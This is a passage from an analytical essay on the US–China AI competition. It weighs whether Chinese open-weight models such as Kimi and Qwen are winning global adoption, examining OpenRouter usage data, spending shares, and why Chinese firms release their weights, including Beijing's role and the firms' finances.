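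In Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin argues that no such lead would be decisive. He expects competitors to replicate AGI, and notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He adds that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has narrowed from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three, even as the United States tightened export controls. But four years is a long time in AI, and if AI research accelerates, a three-month lead could matter more than a one-year lead does now.

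Which view is right probably depends on the task. For processing invoices or answering routine customer questions, extra capability soon stops being worth its price, as Graylin suggested in telling DW that most customers do not need the best model. In cyber operations or scientific research, the aim is often to outperform competitors. China could therefore lead in everyday use while the United States kept the advantage in the areas that most worry its military planners.

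### Other writers on the same thesis

Others had made much the same case before Demarais, who had K2.6's ranking as new evidence. In October 2025, the Daily Caller's *China Could Win AI Fight*, also published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued that Beijing was competing to spread AI cheaply rather than to develop the best technology. A month later, Borràs described open models and practical applications as China's route to quicker economic results and international influence.

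Wang and Hung, writing in The Diplomat 12 days after her article appeared, describe a different way of winning. They compare China's approach to Mao Zedong's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside" in the Chinese civil war. Chinese companies take the cheaper parts of the market first, as they did with solar panels, until sellers of premium models can no longer sustain their prices. This argument does not depend on lock-in, because American companies would lose the revenue even if customers switched from one cheap Chinese model to another every week.

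Wang and Hung claim that Chinese models provide 99% of the capability at 5% of the price. These figures match their comparison of two models on one coding benchmark, where MiniMax M2.5 scored 80.2% at about $0.15 a task and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% at about $3.00. They acknowledge that OpenAI and Google keep clear leads in mathematical and abstract reasoning, but argue that businesses mostly pay for coding, document processing and customer service, where they believe China has caught up.

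Wu (2026), in *Are the US' AI models better than China's?*, also expects cheap models to reduce the profit margins on expensive ones. After Kimi K3's release in July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) raised the possibility that America's best models would become costly niche products. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, is closer to Demarais, arguing that China wants international adoption because it recognises that the country with the most powerful model may not become the dominant AI power.

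JPMorganChase's analysts see the United States and China as making different bets, neither of which has been won yet. The United States is betting that frontier capability brings lasting strategic advantage, and American firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025, five times as much as Chinese firms. China is betting on adoption and on integrating AI into physical systems. The analysts agree with Demarais that cheaper models will win in most applications and that Chinese suppliers could influence technical standards in developing countries. They nevertheless think that the United States is ahead overall, but that China is gaining where gains are hardest to reverse.

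They also give reasons to doubt that openness will win in the long run. Adoption may slow if users distrust a model's origins or security, even when anyone can download it. Organisations that build their AI systems on American cloud platforms and developer tools are also less likely to leave them. This is lock-in too, but it favours the United States, and it can persist even when the model running on those platforms is Chinese.

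One of their arguments for China applies poorly to open-weight models. JPMorganChase expects each deployment of a cheap model to generate data and feedback that strengthen the developer's ecosystem. But when a customer runs K2.6 on its own servers, Moonshot does not see the text. The feedback comes mainly from people who use Chinese companies' own services and from outside developers who choose to publish their improvements.

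Brookings divides the competition into efficiency, adoption and physical integration, which includes robots, cars and phones. It attributes China's approach partly to Chinese companies having less money and fewer advanced chips. The approach Demarais treats as a strategy may therefore be partly a necessity. In *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, a Brookings podcast from June, the participants put the United States ahead in software and agents and China ahead in physical AI.

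Other experts are reluctant to name a winner. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) says the two countries' races are so different that it is hard to judge whose strategy is better. James Landay, a Stanford computer scientist, told Scientific American that the success of Chinese open-weight models does not mean China will win.

### Objections to the race metaphor

Some critics think asking who is winning is a mistake. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, objects to the American government's picture of a contest with one finish line and one victor. He thinks the United States is ahead at the frontier and in computing power, but argues that it and China are following different paths and that neither can achieve true dominance. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, adds that no government or company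 has a clear idea of what winning would look like.

Demarais avoids part of this criticism by rejecting the race for the most advanced model. But she replaces it with another race, in which the winner's models become the default infrastructure of countries that have not yet chosen. Kahl's objection applies here too, because a country can use Chinese models for public services and American ones for research.

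*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) goes further and argues that talk of a race helps create one. It compares how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek in the months after it released its R1 model in January 2025. American officials saw the Nvidia chips behind R1 as evidence of a leak in export controls, while Chinese state media saw them as evidence that the controls had failed. Reddit users discussed Nvidia's share price, and engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, pointed out that DeepSeek still relied on Nvidia's software.

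Liu and Widder describe a loop in which officials use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof that the race is real. For example, export controls led Nvidia to make a less powerful chip for China. DeepSeek did well with it, and American officials used that success to argue for more controls.

Companies also have an interest in the loop. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the American tech industry has used fear of China to promote policies including military partnerships and lighter regulation. Like a race for capability, a race for adoption can justify new spending. Brookings, for instance, proposes that the American government offer grants and subsidised computing to developers of open models.

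People in China use the race metaphor too. Tan and Li, in *In AI race vs US, China eyes victory in lower prices*, report that Chinese AI leaders increasingly see themselves as running a different race. *Beyond the AI race* (2026), from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, asks instead whether the two countries can turn competition into cooperation.

These critics give good reasons to distrust scoreboards and to ask who benefits from them, but they do not show that Demarais is wrong about dependence. A government that builds its public services on Qwen and later cannot afford to replace it has a problem whether or not China and the United States are in a race.

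## How much of the world's AI use the ranking shows

Kimi K2.6 was almost certainly not the most-used AI in the world, although Demarais inferred that it was from its rank on OpenRouter. Three weeks before the week K2.6 ranked first, OpenAI said its APIs were processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute. At that rate, they would process K2.6's weekly total of 1.88 trillion tokens in just over two hours.

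The comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI's traffic is spread over many models and people also used K2.6 outside OpenRouter. But a single OpenAI model with only a tenth of that API traffic would have processed about 15 trillion tokens a week. To match that, K2.6 would have needed seven times as much use elsewhere as it had on OpenRouter. Even if Moonshot's entire revenue of just over $100 million a year had come from K2.6, with nine-tenths of the input at the cached price, it would have paid for only about 6 trillion tokens a week. Free chat users and other providers would have had to account for the rest.

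### What OpenRouter leaves out

OpenRouter counts only the requests that developers send through it. Liu notes that this excludes model companies' own APIs, cloud platforms, private servers, and consumer apps and websites.

The first two probably take away many of the largest customers. A company that has settled on one model gains little from a marketplace and can avoid its 5.5% fee by buying directly. Google said in *I/O 2026* (2026) that more than 375 of its cloud customers had each processed over a trillion tokens in the previous 12 months.

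Measured by users, consumer apps are a much larger omission. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the end of March, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026) put the company's total at 1.2 billion users in September. Google's Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). OpenRouter had about 8 million users in May, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), although some of them run apps with many users of their own.

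These omissions mostly make closed American models look less popular than they are. Leaving out private servers does the same to open-weight models, the only ones that can run there without the developer's involvement. Nobody outside a company knows how many tokens its own copy of Qwen or Kimi processes. OpenRouter also has little data on use inside China, where people can go straight to Chinese companies' apps and APIs. The ranking therefore misses a great deal of Chinese models' use as well.

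### OpenRouter's size next to Google and OpenAI

Google and OpenAI report their API traffic in tokens per minute. OpenAI's figure of 15 billion a minute is equivalent to about 151 trillion a week. OpenRouter processed 27 trillion tokens in the week that began on 30 March, or 18% of OpenAI's figure.

The table repeats this calculation for Google. OpenRouter's volume for May is a range because sources differ. OpenRouter (2026) gave a round 25 trillion tokens a week when it announced new funding, while National Business Daily counted 28.9 trillion. *OpenRouter Now Processes More Than a Quadrillion Tokens a Year* (2026), by the investor Menlo Ventures, puts the annual rate at about 1.5 quadrillion, or 28.8 trillion a week, which fits the higher number.

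| Date in 2026 | Compared with | Its tokens per week (trillions) | OpenRouter's tokens per week (trillions) | OpenRouter as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of March | OpenAI's APIs | 151 | 27 | 18% |
| May | Google's model APIs | 192 | 25–29 | 13–15% |
| May | All Google products | about 730 | 25–29 | 3–4% |
| September | Google's model APIs | 323 | 127 | 39% |

K2.6's winning total was about half a percent of Google's and OpenAI's combined API traffic, based on the March and May figures. That share would be smaller if the comparison also included Anthropic, the other clouds and Chinese companies' own services.

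The last row gives less support to critics who dismiss OpenRouter as tiny. Rijo reports that Google's API traffic grew by 40% in three months, to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. OpenRouter grew much faster, with its weekly volume more than quadrupling between late May and mid-September, when Yicai Global reported 127 trillion tokens. By November it had reached 210 trillion. A marketplace of that size is a substantial part of the API business, even if free offers account for some of the growth.

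These percentages are rough. Companies' tokenizers differ, and neither Google nor OpenAI said whether its rate was an average or a peak. If it was a peak, multiplying it by the minutes in a week overstates the total. The companies may also count cached text differently, which could change the token count for agents severalfold. The totals also overlap, since a request that reaches Gemini through OpenRouter presumably appears in Google's API count too.

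Google's largest total, 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, is the least comparable to OpenRouter's. It covers all the company's products, so it may include text generated in services whose users didn't choose a model or notice they were using one. Developers on OpenRouter usually pick a model by name. The 3–4% in the table is useful for judging how much computation passes through OpenRouter, but it is a poor measure of which models people prefer.

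### Who uses OpenRouter, and for what

The most detailed evidence comes from *State of AI*, the study of more than 100 trillion tokens by researchers at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenRouter, so both had an interest in the result. Most of the analysis covers 3 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, when OpenRouter was much smaller. By November 2026, it was processing 100 trillion tokens every three or four days.

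The researchers had the model, time and number of tokens for billions of requests, but not the text. To learn what people were doing, they used OpenRouter's labels for about 0.25% of prompts and responses. A Google text classifier assigned subjects, such as programming or role-playing games, based on up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. The researchers discarded labels with a confidence score below 50%.

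This method has two weaknesses. The sample covers only users who agreed to take part in return for lower prices, so it probably has too many price-sensitive users and too few firms with confidential material. The classifier also used only 1,000 characters of each prompt, about 250 tokens, whereas programming requests often exceeded 20,000 tokens. When an agent sent the request, the classifier may have read little more than the standing instructions at the top of the prompt.

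The finding that programming grew from 11% to more than half of all tokens during 2025 is based on these labels. The 11% is uncertain because the researchers date it to early 2025 but also say that consistent labels began only in May.

Over the same period, Chinese open-weight models' share of weekly tokens rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. It averaged 13% over the year, compared with 13.7% for open-weight models from other countries and about 70% for closed models from outside China. Moonshot was still a minor supplier. All its models together processed 0.92 trillion tokens in those 13 months, about half of what K2.6 handled in the week it topped the ranking.

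People also used the models for different things. Programming and technology made up more than 80% of the tokens for Anthropic's Claude. Role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two-thirds of DeepSeek's tokens, while programming made up 40% to 60% of the tokens for Alibaba's Qwen. Across all Chinese open-weight models, programming and technology accounted for 39% of tokens and role-play for 33%. A Chinese model's high token count in 2025 could therefore mean that software firms had adopted it, or that a popular storytelling app had. Chris Clark's remark about American firms' agents suggests that adoption by software firms had become more important by 2026.

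The researchers inferred users' locations from billing addresses. More than half of usage came from outside the United States, and Asia's share of spending rose from about 13% to 31%. But 83% of tokens were in English and only 5% in simplified Chinese. The regional breakdown is by continent, which groups Singapore with Bangladesh, so it is of little use for testing Demarais's forecast about developing countries.

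OpenRouter is most useful to developers who compare prices, switch often or combine several models, and someone content with a single model has little reason to join. Its users are therefore unusually open to a cheap new model, so *State of AI* goes too far in calling their traffic a representative cross-section of how people use language models.

### Token share and spending share

A company can process many tokens and earn little from them. Spending share corrects for this by multiplying each model's tokens by its price. If model i processes tᵢ tokens at an average price of pᵢ, its spending share is

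pᵢtᵢ / (p₁t₁ + p₂t₂ + … + pₙtₙ)

where the sum runs over all n models. The same formula works for companies.

Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) applied it to the four weeks before 14 April, just before K2.6 came out. The website estimated an average price for each company and found that Anthropic had 12.3% of the tokens but 46.3% of the spending.

| Company | Token share | Price per million tokens | Share × price | Spending share |
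|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.3% | $7.95 | 97.8 | 46.3% |
| OpenAI | 9.8% | $5.25 | 51.5 | 24.2% |
| Xiaomi | 13.0% | $1.47 | 19.1 | 9.0% |
| Google | 13.3% | $1.12 | 14.9 | 7.0% |
| Z.ai | 6.0% | $1.82 | 10.9 | 5.2% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 12.7% | $0.77 | 9.8 | 4.6% |
| MiniMax | 9.5% | $0.48 | 4.6 | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek | 6.3% | $0.30 | 1.9 | 0.9% |
| StepFun | 4.8% | $0.16 | 0.8 | 0.4% |
| xAI and Nvidia | 1.3% | – | 0.6 | 0.3% |
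| Total | 89.0% | – | 211.8 | 100% |

Anthropic's 97.8 is 46.2% of the 211.8 total, which matches Codesota's result apart from rounding. The six Chinese companies led Anthropic, OpenAI and Google combined in tokens, 52% to 35%, but were far behind them in spending, 22% to 78%.

The token shares add up to only 89%. OpenRouter's chart groups companies outside the weekly top nine as "Others", and Codesota did not price their 11% of tokens. If those tokens cost as much as the average of the rest, Anthropic's share of total spending would fall to 41%, still the largest by a wide margin.

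The prices are also estimates. Codesota took them from OpenRouter's catalogue and weighted them by how much different apps used each model. Its estimate for Anthropic, $7.95 per million tokens, looks high. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and the average request in late 2025 had about 6,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens. That comes to $6.25 per million tokens, even without a discount for caching. Codesota may have assumed too much output, or customers may still have been using older, more expensive Claude models. Since other companies also charge more for output and less for cached text, an error of this kind would partly cancel out in the shares.

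Free models could distort the result in the other direction. Nearly half of the Qwen tokens in those four weeks came from the free version of Qwen3.6 Plus in a single week. If Codesota's average price for Qwen did not allow for this, its estimate of what users paid Alibaba was too high.

By the same arithmetic, K2.6 cost about $1.01 per million tokens at Moonshot's prices, with 2% of its tokens as output and no cache discount. Customers would therefore have paid about $1.9 million for its use during the week it ranked first. At the same mix, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5.40 per million tokens, so about 350 billion tokens, less than a fifth of K2.6's total, would have brought in as much money.

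Spending share is also biased, because it makes a successful cheap product look unimportant. If a developer moves a job from Opus 4.6 to K2.6, Anthropic loses $5.40 for every million tokens and the sellers of K2.6 gain $1.01. K2.6 now does all the work, but total spending has fallen by $4.39 per million tokens. Sacra estimates that OpenRouter's own revenue per token had fallen by about 60% by June as cheap models took over more of the traffic. Demarais's claim is about how widely people use Chinese models, so token share is the better measure for it. Spending share is better evidence of which companies can pay for their next model out of sales, and of which tasks customers consider worth a high price.

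By November 2026, Chinese companies had made some progress on spending too. Liu reports that software accounted for 40.2% of spending on OpenRouter, and that writing and implementing code, the largest software task described, accounted for 16.2% of the platform's total. Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of the spending on that task. Moonshot had begun to compete for this expensive work, and its Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%, although it was only eighth in the monthly token ranking. DeepSeek's lead in tokens still depended on very low prices. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 had 31% of all tokens on the platform that week but just 5.2% of the spending on this task, which put it sixth.

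### Downloads, company use and surveys

Demarais's other main statistic was that Qwen accounted for more than half of the world's open-source model downloads by March 2026. That count excludes closed models. It also doesn't measure use, because a download on Hugging Face is only a transfer of files. A provider can download a model once and serve thousands of customers with it, while an automated test may download the same small model every time it runs without putting it to any practical use.

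The download count also favours small models, which fit on an ordinary computer, over models as large as K2.6. OpenRouter's ranking underrepresents small models, as OpenRouter acknowledges in its study, because they are the ones people most often run themselves. This is why Qwen can dominate downloads while DeepSeek or Moonshot leads in tokens.

Derivative models are versions that outsiders have made by training a downloaded model further, such as Singapore's national model and the adaptations to African languages. Counting them gives a better idea of what developers build on. It is also the most relevant of these measures to Demarais's argument about standards, since somebody has put work into a particular base model. But a hobbyist's abandoned experiment counts as much as a government's public service, and a single popular model can attract thousands of such experiments.

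American companies' use of Chinese models matters for a different reason, which is that these companies can afford the alternatives. CNBC's figure of 6% to 13% for February is far below the 44% of all OpenRouter tokens that Chinese models in the top ten alone had that month. Both figures could be right if CNBC's covers only American companies, since the platform's total also includes hobbyists and users abroad. In that case, most of the early use of Chinese models came from those other users, and Clark's description of Chinese models as heavily used by American firms' agents would apply to a fairly small group of firms, at least in February.

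Surveys of business spending can cover the direct contracts and cloud purchases that OpenRouter misses, but they depend on what managers know. A manager who buys a customer-service program may not know that it runs on Qwen, and one who rents Kimi from an American cloud company may report the cloud company as the supplier. Surveys also give most weight to established firms with formal budgets, which tend to buy closed models. *State of AI* describes closed models as still setting the standard for regulated and corporate work. A survey could therefore show American companies far ahead in the same month that Chinese models led on OpenRouter, and both could be accurate.

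### Whether the ranking is an early signal

OpenRouter's defenders can accept all of this and still value the ranking as a possible sign of what other AI customers would choose if they could switch as freely as developers on OpenRouter. Most customers are slow to change because they have annual contracts, security reviews and staff who know one product. Developers on OpenRouter face none of these constraints. SiliconANGLE describes OpenRouter's data as a widely used signal of adoption and pricing trends.

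*State of AI* found that capable new open models gained significant use within weeks, and OpenRouter's shift towards Chinese models was visible in 2025, before Washington magazines began debating it. But the shift is an early sign of a wider change only if the rest of the market follows, and so far closed models have not lost enough customers to affect the totals noticeably. Google's API traffic grew by about two-thirds between May and September 2026. Codesota found that even on OpenRouter, Anthropic's tokens multiplied by 5.5 in the year to April, although its share fell by half. Much of the growth in the use of Chinese models seems to have come from work that developers would not have paid Claude's prices for.

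Because switching is easy, the ranking also includes many users who are only trying a model. *State of AI* followed groups of users who first tried a model in the same month. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using it five months later, while most groups shrank much faster. DeepSeek struggled to form a stable group despite its high volume, although some of its users came back after trying other models. For a cheap model, these returns may be a better sign of lasting preference than ranking first for a week.

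## Why Chinese companies release their weights, and what part the state plays

When a developer runs Kimi K2.6 through an outside provider, Moonshot earns nothing. Demarais presents the free release of such models as Beijing's offer to the world, which suggests a national plan. The companies talk more about customers, reputation and computing power. Her forecast depends partly on which account is right, because a government may keep paying for influence abroad long after a company would have stopped giving its product away.

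*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and its DigiChina project, found that Chinese organisations had made many separate decisions to release their models openly. By December 2025 more than a dozen organisations, including start-ups, university laboratories and some of the country's largest technology companies, were releasing powerful open models. Their resources and business models differed, and the researchers thought it uncertain whether any of those business models would be profitable in the long run.

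### Why Moonshot opened its models

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, used to think that closed models would win because they attracted more talent and capital. In a March 2024 interview quoted in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), he said that open-sourcing a leading model would "very likely be irrational", though laggards might do it "to stir things up".

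Within two years Moonshot had itself fallen behind. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and drew users away from Moonshot's Kimi app, whose monthly audience fell from more than 20 million to about 9 million by the end of the year, according to Sacra's *Moonshot AI*. Moonshot had spent about $100 million on advertising in 2024. It cut that spending, and releasing the weights of the first Kimi K2 in July 2025 allowed it to start reaching customers through other businesses.

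Selling more at home was an unattractive alternative. *China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI* (Ngai and Leung, 2026) estimates that the Chinese software market is about a quarter the size of the American one, partly because Chinese firms often build their own tools. An investor quoted in the paper adds that customers compare the price of AI with that of the office labour it replaces, which costs much less in China. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) also found that text models earn little in China and that demand from abroad has become the main source of growth. At Moonshot, foreign revenue overtook domestic revenue in February 2026.

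Open weights also help Kimi spread among foreign companies that do not want to send their text to a server in Beijing, because they can use it through American hosts such as Fireworks and Together AI. In an internal letter reported by SiliconANGLE (2026), Yang told employees that overseas revenue had risen almost fourfold since the release of the open-weight K2 Thinking in November 2025. But K2 Thinking was also much stronger than its predecessors, so the increase does not show how much openness contributed. The customers who most distrust a Chinese host also added little to Moonshot's overseas revenue, since they were paying other hosts.

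Yang gave a different reason in August 2025, when an interviewer asked him whether open release was a belief or a market manoeuvre. He said it was a mixture, and that it helped Moonshot find more customers. His example was a start-up that uses its own specialised tools to train a legal agent on top of K2. Moonshot would probably never have built that product, but the start-up may later want Moonshot's hosting or technical help.

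Reputation is another reason to release models. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, researchers at Chinese laboratories told outsiders that doing so earned them credibility in the international AI community. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". That is easy to say, but DeepSeek has released its best models for years while earning little from them, which lends his claim some support.

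Free improvements by outsiders are a weaker motive for releasing weights than they seem. Yang said in the same interview that releasing the weights does not help to improve the base model. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, compares Chinese developers to a study group in which everyone learns from everyone else's releases. The two views are compatible, because a law firm's adapted copy of K2 is of little use to Moonshot when it trains the next Kimi, but a rival laboratory's methods may be very useful. K2.6, for example, has a type of mixture-of-experts design that DeepSeek used successfully in its models of December 2024 and January 2025. But a company that kept its own weights closed could still learn from other companies' releases, so mutual learning explains the speed of Chinese progress better than it explains any one company's decision to release its weights.

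### The shortage of computing power

Moonshot has also struggled to serve its existing customers. After it released K2.5 in January 2026, its API capacity quickly became tight, and some business customers made commitments and prepayments worth tens of millions of dollars to secure priority, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). In July, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it introduced K3. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow who studies Chinese technology policy, told Scientific American that open weights let such a company draw on computing capacity "that other people have invested in and built up". He thinks limited access to chips makes open release more attractive but does not fully explain it.

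Kotasthane and colleagues go further and call the chip-shortage explanation a myth. They point to idle capacity at Chinese cloud providers, and argue that if scarcity were the main motive, the companies with the most chips would keep their models closed. But Alibaba has the largest cloud infrastructure in China and has released more open models than anyone else there. Meta also released its Llama models, though it faced no export controls.

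Moonshot turns away paying subscribers, so it probably doesn't have enough chips. Idle servers elsewhere in China may be of little help, since Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 accelerators working together. The shortage was therefore probably a motive for Moonshot to release its weights. But companies with plenty of chips, such as Alibaba and Meta, can also have good reasons to release weights, so a shortage can't explain Chinese open models in general.

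### What the companies sell

Moonshot makes money from subscriptions and its API. International subscriptions to Kimi cost between $19 and $199 a month. The more expensive plans offer larger allowances and let more agents work at once. Moonshot also sends engineers to help companies such as Kingsoft Cloud deploy its models. Anyone can compete with the API by hosting the same weights, so Moonshot has to persuade customers to pay for the surrounding software, for better service or for early access to the next model.

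Alibaba is in a stronger position because it also sells cloud computing. A customer can download Qwen for free and then pay Alibaba for servers to run it, storage and technical support. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has said that open source benefits the company by increasing demand for AI and therefore for computing. He contrasts companies like Alibaba with "pure-play model developers", which struggle to make money from free models. Moonshot is much closer to being a pure-play developer.

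Alibaba's cloud revenue was 34% higher in the quarter ending September 2025 than a year earlier, and its AI-related revenue had at least doubled. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute much of this growth to developers who build on Qwen. But Alibaba's figures do not separate those developers from other cloud customers, and many people who use Qwen run it on their own machines or on an American cloud. Singapore's decision to build its national model on Qwen may bring Alibaba business from across Southeast Asia, but it does not oblige the government to use Alibaba's servers.

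DeepSeek and Z.ai, a Beijing company known in China as Zhipu, have no large cloud business of their own. Meinhardt and colleagues describe them as working with many cloud and computing providers. DeepSeek has reportedly installed its models on the premises of Chinese public bodies, and by March 2025 at least 72 local government agencies had adopted localised versions. Open weights make this business easier because officials can keep sensitive records on their own computers.

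### What Beijing encourages and what it orders

The Chinese government has supported open-source AI since before any of these models existed. Its 2017 AI plan promoted open source as a way to combine the efforts of universities, companies and the state. The AI Plus policy encourages academic institutions to consider open-source contributions alongside publications when they assess performance. This gives researchers an incentive to contribute, but it does not require Moonshot to publish anything.

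The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, adds agents and robots to the AI Plus programme. Policy Circle's *China's AI strategy is built for the world beyond America* reports that Beijing expects AI-related industries to be worth more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030. Cheap models that factories can adapt to their own machines suit this goal well, so Beijing has a reason to want open models at home. This domestic goal gives it much less reason to share them with the rest of the world, because Chinese factories would benefit just as much if foreigners could not download the weights.

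The reason to share open models abroad is diplomatic. China's president, Xi Jinping, attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. In his speech, published in English by Xinhua (Xi, 2026), he urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He also offered 5,000 training places to people from developing countries over five years and welcomed the founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is based in Shanghai and has 29 founding members.

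Xi mentioned open source only in that one sentence. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, reads the speech as a restatement of existing policy because China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative contained a very similar line. He had expected a stronger endorsement if Beijing were fully committed, because open models are its best selling point abroad. Xi ended with a proverb about wise men adapting to change, which Sheehan takes as a possible hint that the policy could change.

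Ke Jixin, a vice-minister of industry and information technology, made a more definite promise at the conference, saying that China would "provide open-source, high-performance large models to the world" (Shanghai Municipal Government, *AI integration, wider use will empower industries*, 2026). Companies own the best-known of those models, so his ministry can keep that promise only if the companies continue to cooperate.

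The state also helps pay for AI development, though little of this help depends on whether a company releases its model. Provincial governments issue vouchers that cover 20% to 50% of the cloud computing cost of training a model. Some local governments have built computing centres that then stood largely idle. Visitors to the conference heard that local officials also offer office space and introductions to city and provincial leaders, and that start-ups often value the introductions most. Researchers cited by Meinhardt and colleagues found that support for open models came mainly from favourable conditions like these and seldom from direct subsidies to developers, although some local governments have started to fund open-source projects.

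DeepSeek's history also suggests that the state became interested in open models only after companies had developed them. The company grew out of a private hedge fund and seems to have had little or no direct state support. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a high-level symposium only after DeepSeek's V3 model had attracted wide attention. Kotasthane and colleagues found no evidence that the party-state was involved in the breakthrough, and think the enthusiastic foreign response persuaded Beijing that open models could be useful.

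Kristy Loke, who contributed to the report by Graylin and colleagues, sees more of a strategy. She argues that American sanctions since 2018 pushed China's leaders towards openness, culminating in Xi's speech. But she means openness broadly, including sharing knowledge and infrastructure, and says that whether future Chinese AI takes the form of open-weight releases is "almost beside the point". A government could follow the strategy she describes and still let Moonshot keep its next model's weights private.

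In China, it is not always clear whether the state is encouraging companies or directing them. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that officials at the conference used careful language to give guidance that companies interpret and may benefit from following. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on the day Xi spoke, and DigiChina described the release as "seemingly coordinated". It may have been, but the conference is China's biggest AI event of the year, and a company seeking publicity would not need an order to launch there.

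Chinese lab leaders told Graylin that they felt no government pressure to close their models, even though newspapers were reporting that regulators were considering limits on foreign access. They said Alibaba had kept certain models closed for business reasons. The leaders may not have been fully candid, because executives who depend on official goodwill have good reason not to complain about the government to foreign visitors.

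Beijing does give orders on other matters. Moonshot had a Cayman Islands holding company, which made it easier for foreigners to invest. After regulators changed their approach, it has had to unwind that company and move investors' stakes to its Chinese operating company, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* and later reports. Some DeepSeek executives have reportedly faced travel restrictions. Beijing could use the same power to tell companies what to do with their weights. So far it seems to have left that decision to them, because releasing weights has served both their commercial interests and its diplomacy.

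State ownership could reduce the companies' independence. Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and that central and local governments are seeking shares in start-ups. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator, invested in Moonshot in May 2026. Companies that plan to expand abroad often resist state investment because it may make foreign customers distrust them. The companies may therefore become less useful to Beijing as it more openly uses them as instruments of policy.

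### Whether the companies can afford it

Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million in early March 2026. Sacra estimates that its annualised revenue was $200 million in April, $300 million in June and about $1 billion in August, after K3 came out. Investors valued the company at $4.3 billion in December 2025 and at roughly $50 billion by October 2026.

LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* compares Moonshot with its rivals. The table converts the reported figures to monthly averages at the exchange rate LatePost uses for MiniMax. The valuations of DeepSeek and Z.ai come from China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

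| Company | Revenue reported for 2026 | Monthly average | Monthly rate claimed or estimated for August | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | $142 million, January–June | $24 million | $133 million | $66 billion |
| MiniMax | $117 million, January–June | $20 million | over $67 million | – |
| DeepSeek | $71 million, January–July | $10 million | – | $74 billion |
| Moonshot | – | – | $83 million | $50 billion |

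Z.ai's claimed revenue rate for August is more than five times its monthly average in the first half of the year. Demand may have grown that fast, or the two figures may measure different things. LatePost points out that ARR can mean annual recurring revenue, which counts only regular payments such as subscriptions, or annual run rate, which scales all recent revenue up to a full year. A single large project or a busy month can inflate a run rate. Neither Z.ai nor MiniMax has made clear which it uses, so their reported half-year revenue is the safer guide.

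A heavily used model can still bring its developer little revenue. DeepSeek's V4 Flash led OpenRouter's ranking for seven weeks from May, yet the company earned only about $10 million a month from all its business. Even so, its revenue in the first seven months of 2026 was about ten times its revenue for all of 2025.

Revenue is also a poor guide to profit. Supplying traditional software to one more customer costs almost nothing, but every answer from a model uses computing power, so a company's costs rise as its model becomes more popular. Kotasthane and colleagues cite an estimate that training a leading open-weight model costs around $200 million in 2026, or two-thirds of Moonshot's annualised revenue in June. The estimate excludes staff and may exclude much of the experimental work before the final training run.

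Investors have covered the difference. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May and $3.5 billion in July, which together equal about 18 years of revenue at June's rate. In September it applied confidentially to list its shares in Hong Kong, where Z.ai and MiniMax already trade, and it hopes to raise $3 billion. Sacra expects the listing in early 2027. A listing would bring more money for chips, but Moonshot would have to publish its accounts and explain to shareholders why it lets other companies sell its main product.

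Moonshot has already started to charge more. K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, more than three times the price of K2.6, although K3 is larger and better. DeepSeek raised the prices of its best models in August. Computing capacity is still short across the industry, and Z.ai, which has nearly 7 million API users, recently put more than 50,000 additional Chinese-made chips into service, according to LatePost. Companies that are short of chips and must still pay for their next model have little reason to keep prices as low as when they were looking for their first foreign customers.

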